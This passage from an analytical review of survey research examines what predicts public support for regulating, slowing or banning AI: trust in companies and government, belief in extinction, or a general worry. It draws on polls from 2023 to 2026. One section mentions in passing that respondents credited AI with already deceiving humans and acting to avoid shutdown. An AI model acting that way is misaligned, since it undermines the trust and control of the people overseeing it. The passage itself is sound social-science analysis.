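| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | not included | 0.49 | not included | 0.59 |
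| Variance explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

When the analysis did not account for perceived risk, people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of both policies, as the distrust view predicts. Adding perceived risk halved the coefficient on trust for slowing AI. For bans, the remaining coefficient was so close to zero that it could easily be due to chance.

Perceived risk was a far stronger predictor than trust in companies. Based on the published standard deviations, going from the lowest possible trust to the highest is associated with a fall of about 0.7 points in support for slowing AI on the seven-point scale, while going from the lowest perceived risk to the highest is associated with a rise of about 2.8 points.

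Entering trust first, if anything, made it look more important, because variance shared by two predictors is attributed to the one entered first. If perceived risk is entered first instead, the published correlations show that it explains 36% of the variance in support for slowing AI and 41% for bans. Everything else in the full model, including all three kinds of trust, adds only 10 and 5 percentage points. Trust in companies on its own explains 17% and 7%.

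### Whether distrust works through perceived risk

A defender of the distrust view could reply that holding perceived risk constant hides part of the effect of distrust. Someone who reads that an AI company has hidden safety problems may trust the company less, see AI as more dangerous as a result, and decide that the government should slow it down. Perceived risk is then one of the steps by which distrust leads to support, so controlling for it causes the same problem as in Elsey and Moss's model. On this account, −0.27 is a better estimate for slowing AI than −0.14, and trust in companies does matter for bans.

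Bullock and colleagues lean towards this reading. They suggest that trust in the private sector may matter most through its effect on how risky AI seems. Even −0.27 could understate the effect, because their model also holds trust in AI technology constant, and people may trust a chatbot because they trust the company behind it.

The causation could also run the other way. Someone who has always found intelligent machines frightening may distrust any company that builds them, and fear would then explain both their distrust and their support for a slowdown. In that case, the smaller coefficients would be closer to the truth. Respondents answered all the questions in a single sitting, so the data can't show which attitude came first.

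The wording of the questions doesn't clearly separate distrust from perceived risk. A person who says that creators can't control future versions of their AI is expressing low trust and also describing a danger. Some of the overlap between the two may come from asking about nearly the same thing twice.

Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which could exaggerate the importance of perceived risk. 71% supported regulation that slows AI, but 37% opposed it when the question was reversed, compared with the 29% or so that consistent answers would have given. The questions about perceived risk and bans all asked for agreement, so a person with this habit would score high on both, while the questions about trust in companies used a different format. But a habit that moves answers by a few points probably can't account for coefficients of 0.49 and 0.59.

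### What the trust-in-government result means

Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust government more also support restrictions more. This holds only among people with the same levels of trust in companies and AI technology. In the raw data, trust in government has almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05) or for bans (−0.01).

In this survey, people who trusted governments on AI usually also trusted companies and chatbots, and people with this broad trust wanted fewer restrictions. Trust in government is associated with more support only after the model removes this shared trust. The positive coefficient therefore describes people who trust government more than one would expect from their trust in companies and technology. This is a reasonable test of the idea that regulation requires faith in government, but a campaign that looked for supporters among people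 who trust government would find less support than it expected.

Another problem with the index is that two of its three questions ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which someone can believe while still distrusting governments. Respondents seem to have made this distinction, since the average answer was 3.1 out of 7 for trust and 4.8 for each question about power.

Bullock and colleagues checked this by rerunning the models with only the question about trust. Before they added perceived risk, the coefficient fell from 0.23 to 0.09 for slowing AI and from 0.20 to 0.09 for bans. Both estimates remained statistically significant, but much of the original link seems to have come from believing that governments can regulate AI. It makes sense that support would depend on that belief, because there is little point in backing a law that nobody could enforce. The raw correlations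 for the trust question are negative, at −0.28 for slowing AI and −0.20 for bans.

In these rerun models, trust in companies was not significantly linked to support for bans, even before perceived risk was added. It was still significantly linked to support for slowing AI, at −0.21 without perceived risk and −0.10 with it.

### What the perceived-risk index leaves open

The large coefficients for perceived risk don't show whether worry about everyday harms or belief in extinction better predicts support for bans. The index is an average of four equally weighted statements, one that AI is likely to cause human extinction and three about harm. A coefficient of 0.59 for the average could mean that all four predict support about equally, or that the extinction statement accounts for most of the relationship or hardly any of it.

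The items would be simple to separate, because Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis's own report on the supplement, *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (2023), already puts them in different indexes. One index combines the extinction statement with questions about whether humanity can control powerful AI and how important AI safety is, and another contains the three harm statements. People who scored higher on either index supported global bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids more strongly. But the report's regressions only used demographic traits to predict each index, so they can't show which index predicts support better when the other is held constant.

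Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues have put the raw answers and analysis code for *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* online for any researcher who wants to test a prediction. Nobody appears to have published a version of the model with the extinction item separate from the others. The index has a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88, which implies that the four answers correlate at about 0.65 on average. Despite this overlap, a sample of 1,100 should be large enough to detect a big difference between them.

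Such an analysis would still not compare extinction with job loss, misinformation or privacy. The harm statements say only that robots or AIs "may be harmful" to someone, so a person who expects AI to wipe out humanity should agree with all three. Saying that AI *may* harm people is also a much weaker claim than saying that it is *likely* to cause extinction. If the harm items predicted support better, that might only be because they detected mild unease better.

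### A larger survey with a different result

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, gives the distrust view much less support. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents' average agreement "that AI requires regulation" was 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7.

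To measure perceived risk, they asked "do you think that AI presents an opportunity or a risk to human society?", with answers from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". To measure trust, they asked how much confidence people had in technology companies and in their country's government. They sorted the answers to each question into low, neutral and high, and ran a regression that compared people within the same country and pooled the results.

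People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. Those who correctly answered three factual questions about AI, such as which of four companies is known for developing it, scored 0.26 points higher than the rest. Support did not differ significantly by political ideology or by trust in government, though people with high trust scored 0.12 points higher.

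Support was 0.13 points higher among people with high trust in technology companies than among people with low trust (standard error 0.08). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.29, so the gap could be chance, but the interval almost rules out the distrust view's prediction that high trust goes with lower support. Lundgren and Tallberg also tested whether trust predicted agreeing at all that AI requires regulation. In that test, high trust in technology companies went with about 30% higher odds of agreeing, and the result was statistically significant.

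The evidence for perceived risk is also weaker than in the AIMS survey. People who called AI neither a risk nor an opportunity were 0.21 points less supportive of regulation than those who saw it as an opportunity, so support doesn't rise steadily with perceived risk. The 0.63-point gap is about as large as that between people with high and low education (0.66) or high and low incomes (0.62). The whole model explained 15% of the variance in support.

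Careless answers may partly explain these results. About 39% of the respondents failed a demanding attention check, and the regression includes them. Someone who clicks the middle of every scale will appear neutral about AI's risks and lukewarm about regulation, which could explain the dip. Someone who clicks the high end of every scale will appear to trust companies and want regulation, which would push the estimate for trust upwards. Lundgren and Tallberg showed that their main experiment gave similar results among attentive respondents, but they didn't report whether this regression, which they had not planned in advance, did too.

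### Why the two results differ

Some of the disagreement between the two studies could come from their different statistical models. Both published the correlations between their measures, which are enough to calculate a simpler model for each study, with perceived risk and trust in companies as the only predictors.

| Standardised coefficient | Slowing AI (Bullock and colleagues) | Banning advanced AI (Bullock and colleagues) | "AI requires regulation" (Lundgren and Tallberg) |
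|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Trust in companies | −0.21 | −0.01 | 0.09 |

The results still disagree. Trust in companies predicts opposition to slowing AI, has no link to views on bans, and goes with slightly *more* agreement that AI requires regulation. Perceived risk is the stronger predictor in every column. Low variation in support can't explain the weak links in the last column, because answers there varied about as much as in the AIMS survey.

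The most obvious difference is in the outcomes. Slowing AI directly restricts what companies want to do, whereas a person can like technology companies and still think AI requires regulation. But if distrust mattered more for harsher policies, it should matter most for bans, and in the AIMS survey it mattered less for bans than for slowing AI.

A better explanation may be that only some of the questions make people choose between government and industry. Two of the three questions about slowing AI mention government regulation. The questions about bans don't specify who would enforce them, and the statement that AI "requires regulation" doesn't specify who would regulate it. Someone who trusts technology companies might think the companies should write the rules themselves.

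Lundgren and Tallberg found some evidence for this view in their main experiment, in which respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in several ways, including whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules. People with high trust in technology companies only slightly preferred government authorities, while people with low trust preferred them more strongly. People who trusted their government also preferred government authorities more strongly. So people who trusted technology companies were no less likely to think that AI required regulation, but they were less keen on having the government write the rules. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers randomised the proposals but not people's trust.

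How the studies measured trust could also matter. A question about technology companies in general covers phone makers and online shops, and a respondent who likes those might not trust an AI developer's safety promises. Bullock and colleagues asked specifically about AI companies and safety. Yet the two measures had almost the same correlation with perceived risk, −0.39 in the AIMS survey and −0.37 in the seven-country survey, so the general question must have measured at least some of the relevant attitudes.

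Measures of trust that ask specifically about AI don't always predict policy views either. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans how much they trusted various actors to develop and manage AI in the public interest, and found no actor for which trust predicted support for developing AI. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a study that tracked American opinion daily, recommends directly comparing how well different measures of trust predict attitudes to AI. It suggests that trust in institutions such as courts and legislatures may be a more useful predictor than trust in other people.

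The surveys were also two and a half years apart. In mid-2023 many respondents would have had only a few months' experience of chatbots, and by the end of 2025 people had far more to base their trust on. The link between distrust and party can change even faster. Pew found that 59% of Americans lacked confidence in AI companies in both 2024 and 2026, but a 12-point gap opened between the parties over that time. Lundgren and Tallberg published this regression only for all seven countries together. Distrust may predict support for regulation among Americans and not elsewhere, but the pooled estimate can't show it.

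Neither study quite tests the argument for the distrust view. If that argument is right, distrust should matter mainly among people who expect AI to cause some harm, and worry should matter more among people who don't expect the companies to prevent it. Someone who thinks the companies are dishonest but their products are harmless has little reason to want a law. Both studies estimated a single coefficient for trust, regardless of how dangerous people thought AI was. If distrust matters only to people who are worried, that coefficient would understate how much it matters to them. Researchers could check this in the AIMS data by letting the coefficient for trust in companies vary with perceived risk.

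## The view that belief in extinction matters in its own right

Governments can respond to most everyday harms after they happen, for example by supporting people who lose their jobs, fining a company that leaks personal data, or ordering a website to take down a fake video. Nobody could make up for human extinction, so someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has a reason to want strict rules before companies build the most powerful systems, even if the chance is small and the delay is expensive. Other worries don't give people this reason, or don't give it as strongly. A person who fears for their job might settle for generous unemployment benefits, and a person who distrusts AI companies might settle for outside inspections.

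If people reason this way, belief in extinction should predict support for pauses and bans even among people who have the same everyday worries and trust companies equally. It could be a much weaker predictor of support for ordinary rules, which almost everyone has some reason to want. This is roughly the pattern in Elsey and Moss's April 2023 survey, where belief in extinction predicted support for a pause but had no robust link with support for an FDA-style regulator.

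The weak link between belief in extinction and support for the regulator may also reflect the survey's timing. ChatGPT had been out for less than five months, and many respondents were probably considering extinction from AI for the first time. Answers that people make up on the spot vary for reasons unrelated to their beliefs, which makes any real link with support look weaker.

The answer scale may have made this worse. In that April survey, which used a worded scale, an estimated 66% of adults thought extinction "not at all likely". In June, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked a new sample for a percentage instead. The median estimate was 15%, the most common was about 1%, and only 13% of adults would have picked exactly zero. The June question covered the period to 2100, which probably explains some of the difference. But people who answered "not at all likely" in April may have held quite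 different beliefs.

Noisy answers about extinction don't alone explain why the two policies gave different results. Noise should also have weakened the link between belief in extinction and support for a pause, but that link still appeared. The strictness of a pause might explain the difference.

### Concern about extinction in YouGov's polls

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat, 23% not very and 17% not at all. In the same poll, YouGov also asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after mentioning the open letter from technology leaders and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". A pause was strongly supported by 41% of adults, moderately supported by 28% and opposed by 13%.

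The pause question came first, so its mention of profound risks could have made people more concerned about extinction. To check, YouGov polled another 1,000 adult citizens a few days later, asked about extinction before the pause, and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. The share concerned was still 46%. YouGov also randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the pause question. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the letter and its concerns, and 60% with a reply from critics added. With about 330 people per version, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

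Respondents to these polls answered questions about both extinction and a pause, which testing the extinction view requires. But YouGov's report breaks the answers down by age and AI use, and doesn't compare support for a pause between people who were and weren't concerned about extinction.

The breakdown by AI use offers little support for the extinction view. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Frequent users were at least as likely as Americans overall to support a pause, but they were also more likely to oppose one, because fewer of them were unsure. If concern about extinction strongly affected views on a pause, this group should have been less likely to oppose it. But frequent users would also lose more from a pause, which may explain some of their opposition.

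The age pattern fits this view even less well. In the second 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 30% of those aged 65 and over. Three years later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens whether AI should be more or less regulated. Overall, 48% said "much more" and 27% "somewhat more". The oldest group chose "much more" most often, at 57%, compared with 46% of people under 30. Unless the age pattern in concern has reversed since 2023, the group least worried about extinction wants the most regulation.

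Older people may have other reasons for wanting regulation, and within each age group, people who fear extinction may still want more regulation than those who don't. If so, a comparison that ignored age would understate how well concern about extinction predicts support for regulation.

The tables for the 2026 poll break down views on regulation by sex, age, race, education, party, 2024 vote, income and region, but not by concern about extinction. They therefore don't show how many of the 45% of respondents who expressed that concern also wanted much more regulation, as 48% of all respondents did.

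One might still argue that concern about extinction better distinguishes people who want much more regulation from those who don't, because it divides the public. In a March 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end humanity and 45% were not. If 84% of people share a worry and only 48% want much more regulation, at least four in ten of those who are worried don't want much more regulation.

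But this advantage depends on which level of concern is counted. In the 2026 AI poll, 45% were *very* concerned about AI replacing human jobs, the same share who were very or somewhat concerned about extinction. Strong worry about jobs could therefore match the demand for much more regulation just as closely.

### Agreeing that extinction should be a priority

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent AI researchers and company leaders signed it. A few days later, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to an online sample of 2,407 adults and adjusted the results to match the American population. An estimated 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When the question was worded in terms of support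 instead of agreement, 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it.

Those results show that many people accept extinction as a serious issue, but agreeing with a statement commits them to nothing, and Rethink Priorities warns that agreement may not carry over to support for specific policies. People can also want regulation without agreeing with the statement. In April, seven weeks earlier, an estimated 70% of adults wanted an FDA-style regulator. If opinion didn't change much in between, at least 11% of adults wanted the regulator but did not agree with the statement.

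Rethink Priorities later asked a fresh sample of 1,101 people why they agreed or disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and an answer could fall under more than one:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
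| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will control AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5% |

Only about 80 people, or 7% of the whole sample, disagreed with the statement and said outright that AI would not cause extinction. Many of the others who disagreed objected to the comparison with nuclear war or thought climate change was more urgent. Someone could give either answer and still believe that AI might eventually kill everyone, so disagreement with the statement is a poor measure of disbelief in extinction.

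Some people who rejected the idea of extinction still saw other risks in AI. One wanted it "carefully used and monitored" to prevent bad effects. Another thought governments using AI on their own citizens were a much greater danger than a rogue system. People like these could support regulation as firmly as anyone who fears extinction, and the more of them there are, the less well belief in extinction will predict that support.

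Young adults were the most concerned about extinction in YouGov's poll, but they were also the most likely to disagree with the statement in Rethink Priorities' first survey. The answers suggest that some may be concerned about AI ending humanity and still put it behind other problems, such as climate change. Among those who disagreed, 43% of the younger half mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of the older half.

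Rethink Priorities did not weight the follow-up sample to match the population, and it analysed only the answers of people who disagreed. The reasons people give may also be rationalisations. Someone who simply likes AI might say that climate change matters more, because that sounds like a better argument.

### Human control as a priority

The Associated Press-NORC poll does little to separate belief in extinction from worries about jobs as explanations for support for regulation, because the answers overlap so much. About eight in ten adults gave high importance to keeping AI under human control. This could reflect fear of extinction, since people who fear it usually argue that it would come from losing control of AI. But about as many adults gave high importance to protecting workers. If each figure is 80%, at least 60% of adults gave both answers, and at least three-quarters of those who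 prioritised human control also prioritised workers.

To a respondent, "human control" could also mean that a doctor makes the final diagnosis or a soldier decides when to fire. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 57% were very concerned about a decline in human oversight of decisions, but only 18% were very concerned about AI ending the human race. Much of the demand for human control therefore probably has little to do with extinction.

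Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans prioritised human control. The parties disagreed much more about speed, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thinking AI was developing too quickly. A difference in how many people value human control therefore doesn't explain that 22-point gap.

Jain's poll found that people who believe in extinction rarely treat it as a pressing political issue. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see it affect their own lives. This weakens the idea that believers demand strict rules because the stakes are so high, but doesn't refute it, since someone who never thinks about AI when voting can still tell a pollster that they want it banned.

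Fear of autonomous AI also doesn't seem to lead most people to support the strictest policies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, yet the public wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. But harming people is much less extreme than causing extinction, and the minority who want to stop AI could be the ones who expect it to kill everyone.

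### Knowledge and fear of superhuman AI

If the early results were weak because people had barely considered extinction, the link should be clearer among people who know more about AI. The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey that bears on this. The institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

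*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the research firm Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. It sorted respondents into high, moderate and low scorers based on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Respondents then read a description of "expert-level" AI, which could match skilled professionals, and later one of "superhuman" AI, which would far exceed them. For each, they rated whether various risks were good reasons not to develop it.

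| Answer | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Concentration of power is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| Mass unemployment is a good reason not to develop expert-level AI | 67% | 61% | 53% |
| Superhuman AI should never be developed, or only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |

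People with higher scores were more likely to see extinction as a reason for restraint and to want strict conditions on superhuman AI. The gap between high and low scorers was 31 points for extinction and 14 for unemployment, as one would expect if learning about AI made extinction seem more relevant. But concentration of power followed almost the same pattern as extinction, so a high scorer who wants strict conditions may be thinking of what a company would do with superhuman AI rather than what the AI would do.

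The score partly measures perceived danger. Respondents scored higher if they believed AI can already deceive humans or act to avoid being shut down, and people who believe this may well worry more about losing control of AI. Low scorers were also less likely to see the benefits of AI as good reasons to develop it. For example, 68% of them said curing diseases was a good reason, compared with 91% of high scorers. Some low scorers may just have been less engaged with the survey.

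Other measures of knowledge give nearly the opposite result. Among people who described their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who work in AI or machine learning. Among those who wanted superhuman AI never developed, or developed only once shown to be safe, 55% said they had no knowledge of AI or only a basic understanding. People who work with AI may know more about it, but their careers also depend on it.

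The survey question's wording is another problem. Almost a quarter of adults called the possible extinction of humanity a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Many of them presumably thought extinction too unlikely to matter, but others may have misread the scale because it applied the word "good" to a catastrophe.

Overall, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety. Bryson Gillette broke down support for the most popular approaches by party, sex, age, income, education, job, AI use and knowledge, but did not publish how support differed between people who took extinction seriously and people who didn't. The survey's owners could quickly make that comparison from the answers they already have.

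### The argument from timing

In September 2026, several figures in the AI industry warned that AI could destroy humanity. Within weeks, polls found that most Americans saw a serious risk to human survival and that large majorities wanted safety standards and government priorities for AI. The warnings may have made people fear extinction, and that fear may have made them want regulation.

But much of the demand for restraint came before the warnings. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In late September, the Associated Press and NORC found that 64% thought so. The two polls used different samples and methods, so they don't provide good evidence of a fall, or any evidence of a rise. Many of the other polls that seem to show growing support asked about different policies. For example, support for safety standards in September can't be compared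 with dissatisfaction with the government's efforts in March.

YouGov has asked about some worries repeatedly, so its polls show more clearly how those worries changed before the September warnings. The table combines the figures in YouGov (2025) with those from April 2023 and spring 2026.

| Poll | Concerned about AI ending humanity | Workers who expected fewer jobs in their industry | Workers concerned about losing their own job or hours |
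|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | not available | not available |
| August 2024 | not available | 48% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | not available | not available |
| June 2025 | 43% | 31% | 35% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | 41% | 36% |

Concern about extinction was no higher in spring 2026 than in April 2023, so a general rise in that concern can't explain any growth in support for regulation over those three years. Personal job worry barely changed either, so it is no better an explanation.

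Between March and June 2025, concern about extinction rose by 6 points. The shares of people very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by 5 points, and the share expecting AI to affect society negatively rose by 7. Any change in support for regulation during those months could therefore be explained equally well by any of these worries.

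Comparing groups over time could offer a better test of the extinction view. YouGov found that since 2023, concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals but not among conservatives. If the view is right, support for regulation should have grown faster among liberals. In September, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too quickly, but a difference at one moment doesn't show how it arose.

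Even if researchers showed that support had grown faster among liberals, at least two other explanations would fit. Democrats have lost confidence in AI companies since 2024, while Republicans have gained some. A Republican president also now runs AI policy, and only 31% of adults approve of how he is handling it, according to Labow, so Democrats who want more regulation may be objecting to his approach. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious", but those answers could reflect any of these attitudes.

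Overall trends also don't show whether the same people changed their minds about both things. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 40 fear extinction and 70 want regulation. A year later, 50 fear extinction and 80 want regulation. Ten people may have become afraid after hearing the warnings and started wanting regulation. Or ten people who already wanted regulation may have become afraid, while ten others began wanting it after a local employer replaced its staff with AI or a company announced a data centre nearby. News about jobs and data centres grew in 2026 alongside the warnings about extinction, so the second explanation is at least as plausible.

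Interviewing the same people before and after the warnings would distinguish these two cases, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of belief in extinction. The Express Tribune attributed September's warnings to people in the industry. Someone who starts wanting regulation after hearing insiders warn that their own products could destroy humanity may have come to fear extinction, or may have concluded that the companies are reckless.

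## The view that one general worry lies behind all the others

Someone who fears deepfakes probably worries about AI taking jobs too. If people who fear one harm from AI tend to fear the rest, their answers about separate risks may mostly reflect a general worry, meaning a broad unease about AI that raises a person's answers on many risks at once. Fear for jobs and belief in extinction would then be like a fever and a headache caused by the same flu. Whichever of the two a survey measured more accurately would look like the better predictor of support for regulation.

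*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) traces the idea of one general worry to the Cultural Theory of Risk, which Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky set out in 1982. According to this theory, people judge dangers through a settled view of the world, so someone alarmed by one technology will usually be alarmed by others. The 2021 survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues fits the theory fairly well, since general values such as egalitarianism and suspicion of technology predicted support for AI regulation much better than expected benefits did.

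For a general worry to explain support for regulation, people who have one worry must tend to have the others, what the worries have in common must predict support, and the details of each worry must add little to that prediction. Most of the evidence concerns only the first condition.

### Agreeing with rival warnings

Campaigners who focus on extinction and campaigners who focus on bias and privacy have often dismissed each other's concerns. The public doesn't seem to divide in this way. In the first wave of a survey series, Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, 4,890 American adults answered questions between July and September 2024, and rated their agreement with three positions on AI:

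- **Danger.** Advanced AI could become a significant danger to humanity, which calls for research, regulation or perhaps a pause.
- **Ethics over speculation.** Problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy deserve more attention than speculative harms.
- **Acceleration.** Developers should advance AI as fast as possible to gain its benefits, and not dwell on the risks.

People who agreed with the first position also tended to agree with the second, even though the second is partly a criticism of the first. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly the same people rank on two questions on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.49. Acceleration correlated negatively with both danger (−0.34) and ethics over speculation (−0.18).

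Rethink Priorities repeated the exercise between February and April 2025 with about 5,600 adults, and showed the statements to 2,818 of them. This time, half of them saw the old ethics statement and half saw a new version that expressed concern about bias and privacy without playing down speculative harms. On a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement was 1.4 for the new ethics statement, 1.0 for the old one, 1.2 for the danger statement and −0.3 for the acceleration statement. Agreement with each statement about risk again correlated positively with agreement with the others and with how much people worried about AI in daily life. Removing the criticism of speculative harms also strengthened the correlation between agreement with the ethics and danger statements. Rethink Priorities suspects that the statements capture "a broad tendency to be concerned about multiple AI risks". It planned a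 third wave for later in 2025 but doesn't appear to have published one.

The habit of agreeing with almost any statement can't be the main explanation for the correlation of 0.49. It would inflate that correlation, but it would also make people who agree with the danger statement more likely to agree with acceleration, and they were less likely to.

The correlation of 0.49 means that the two rankings share only about a quarter of their variance (0.49² ≈ 0.24), so they don't measure the same thing. The underlying attitudes probably overlap more than the answers do, because each ranking comes from a single question and people answer single questions a little carelessly, but it is hard to say how much more. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, the consistency of the eight-concern scale implies a similar average correlation between concerns, about 0.46.

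The danger statement mentions regulation and pauses as well as danger, so some people may have agreed with it because they wanted rules, not because they feared for humanity. The correlation of 0.49 could therefore partly reflect a link between ethical concerns and support for regulation. It also doesn't measure how ethical concerns relate to people's estimates of how likely extinction is.

### Six everyday worries

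Rafe and colleagues compared more worries, using a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024 in which 5,255 adults said how concerned they were about AI making biased decisions, impersonating people, misusing personal information, giving inaccurate information, reducing human connection and taking jobs. Every pair of worries was associated, with a Cramér's V between 0.33 and 0.45 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

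They then sorted respondents with similar patterns of answers into four groups. In three of the groups, people tended to give the same answer to all six questions.

| Group | Share of adults | Most common answer about all six worries | Said AI regulation had not gone far enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned | 44% |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned | 65% |
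| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned | 67% |

The fourth group, 10.6% of adults, gave scattered answers, had the most trust in AI and was the most evenly divided on regulation.

The three groups in the table differ mainly in how strongly they worry. No group worried a lot about jobs but little about impersonation, or the reverse. Rafe and colleagues conclude that the groups are different kinds of people, not points on a single line from low to high concern, but their results look closer to a single line than that suggests. Their method can divide people into groups even when people vary smoothly.

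The same data give much weaker evidence that a general worry predicts support for regulation. The links between the six worries and views on regulation were weak, from 0.09 for bias to 0.17 for impersonation, with job loss at 0.11 and misuse of personal information at 0.13. They were weaker than the links among the worries partly because the worry questions shared a five-point scale, while the regulation question offered three answers. But the table also shows a weak relationship, where dissatisfaction with regulation is 21 points higher among people "very" concerned about everything than among those "somewhat" concerned, and only 2 points higher again among those "extremely" concerned. These differences may be slightly too large because Rafe and colleagues used the regulation answers to help form the groups.

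One explanation is that people who are very concerned already want more regulation, so more worry would barely increase their support. Another is that some people tend to choose the ends of scales. A respondent who ticks "extremely" for all six worries may be no more worried than one who ticks "very", and this habit would make the six worries look more alike than they are.

The general worry may not be about AI. The Extreme Alarm group rated all six driving hazards in the survey, including speeding and drunk driving, as worse problems in their communities than the other groups did, though the differences were small, at most about a quarter of a point on a three-point scale. Some people apparently see more danger everywhere, or say they do. Their support for AI regulation might partly be support for strict rules in general. A pollster could check this by asking about rules on something unrelated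 to AI, such as food safety.

However, people who are extremely worried about AI in general can be fairly relaxed about one use of it. The Moderate Skeptics, rather than the Extreme Alarm group, were the most inclined to think that humans drive better than AI. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to trust, but the Extreme Alarm group distrusted AI the most and still rated its driving almost as highly as the least worried group did.

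### How a regression divides a shared worry

When two worries overlap, a regression has to divide the credit for what they share, and small differences can decide how it does so. Suppose that in an invented survey, worry about jobs has a correlation of 0.45 with support for a licensing law, and worry about extinction has a correlation of 0.40. The two worries have a correlation of 0.60 with each other. With only these two predictors in the model, the standardised coefficients are

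jobs: (0.45 − 0.40 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.60²) = (0.45 − 0.24) / 0.64 = 0.33

extinction: (0.40 − 0.45 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.60²) = (0.40 − 0.27) / 0.64 = 0.20

Each calculation starts with a worry's correlation with support and subtracts the part due to its overlap with the other worry. Dividing by 0.64 adjusts for the share of each worry's variation that remains once the other is held constant. The first worry's correlation is only an eighth larger than the second's, but its coefficient is more than 60% larger. A journalist who saw only the coefficients could easily report that jobs matter far more than extinction.

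Chance alone could reverse the result. In a sample of 1,000 people, correlations of this size are uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction. If a second survey found correlations of 0.42 for jobs and 0.43 for extinction, the coefficients would be 0.25 and 0.28, and extinction would be the stronger predictor.

The original correlations could arise even if neither worry affected support for the law. This would happen if a general worry had a correlation of 0.82 with the answer about jobs, 0.73 with the answer about extinction and 0.55 with support for the law, and nothing else connected the three. Multiplying these in pairs gives the correlations in the example: 0.82 × 0.73 is 0.60, 0.82 × 0.55 is 0.45, and 0.73 × 0.55 is 0.40. The regression would still give jobs a larger coefficient than extinction (0.33 against 0.20), but only because the question about jobs is a slightly better measure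 of the general worry.

For the same reason, a single noisy question about extinction will tend to look like a weaker predictor than an index of several questions about other harms, because averaging cancels out some of the noise. This could also explain why broad measures predict support so well in real surveys. The perceived-risk index in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, which mixes extinction with harm in general, may predict support for slowdown measures because it measures general worry well. The same could be true of Elsey and Moss's catch-all question about good and harm.

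Comparing how much of the variance in support each worry explains gives a fairer picture than comparing coefficients. In the invented survey, worry about jobs explains 20% of the variance on its own and worry about extinction explains 16%, but together they explain only 23%. Of those 23 points, 7 belong to jobs alone, 3 to extinction alone, and 13 to both. More than half of the explained variance therefore can't be credited to either worry alone. Analysts can calculate this breakdown from the same survey answers they use for the regression, and a large shared part would be a reason not to make much of which worry predicts support better.

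### Whether belief in extinction belongs with the rest

There is good evidence that people who have one everyday worry about AI tend to have the others. Some trends and group differences suggest that belief in extinction might be an exception.

If one general worry lay behind all the others, different measures of worry should rise and fall together. Several did in YouGov's polls in spring 2025, but over a longer period two measures moved in opposite directions. The share of American adults who worried at least a fair amount about AI in daily life rose from an estimated 28% in April 2023 to 44% in Rethink Priorities' survey in early 2025. Over almost the same period, concern about AI ending humanity fell by 9 points in YouGov's polls.

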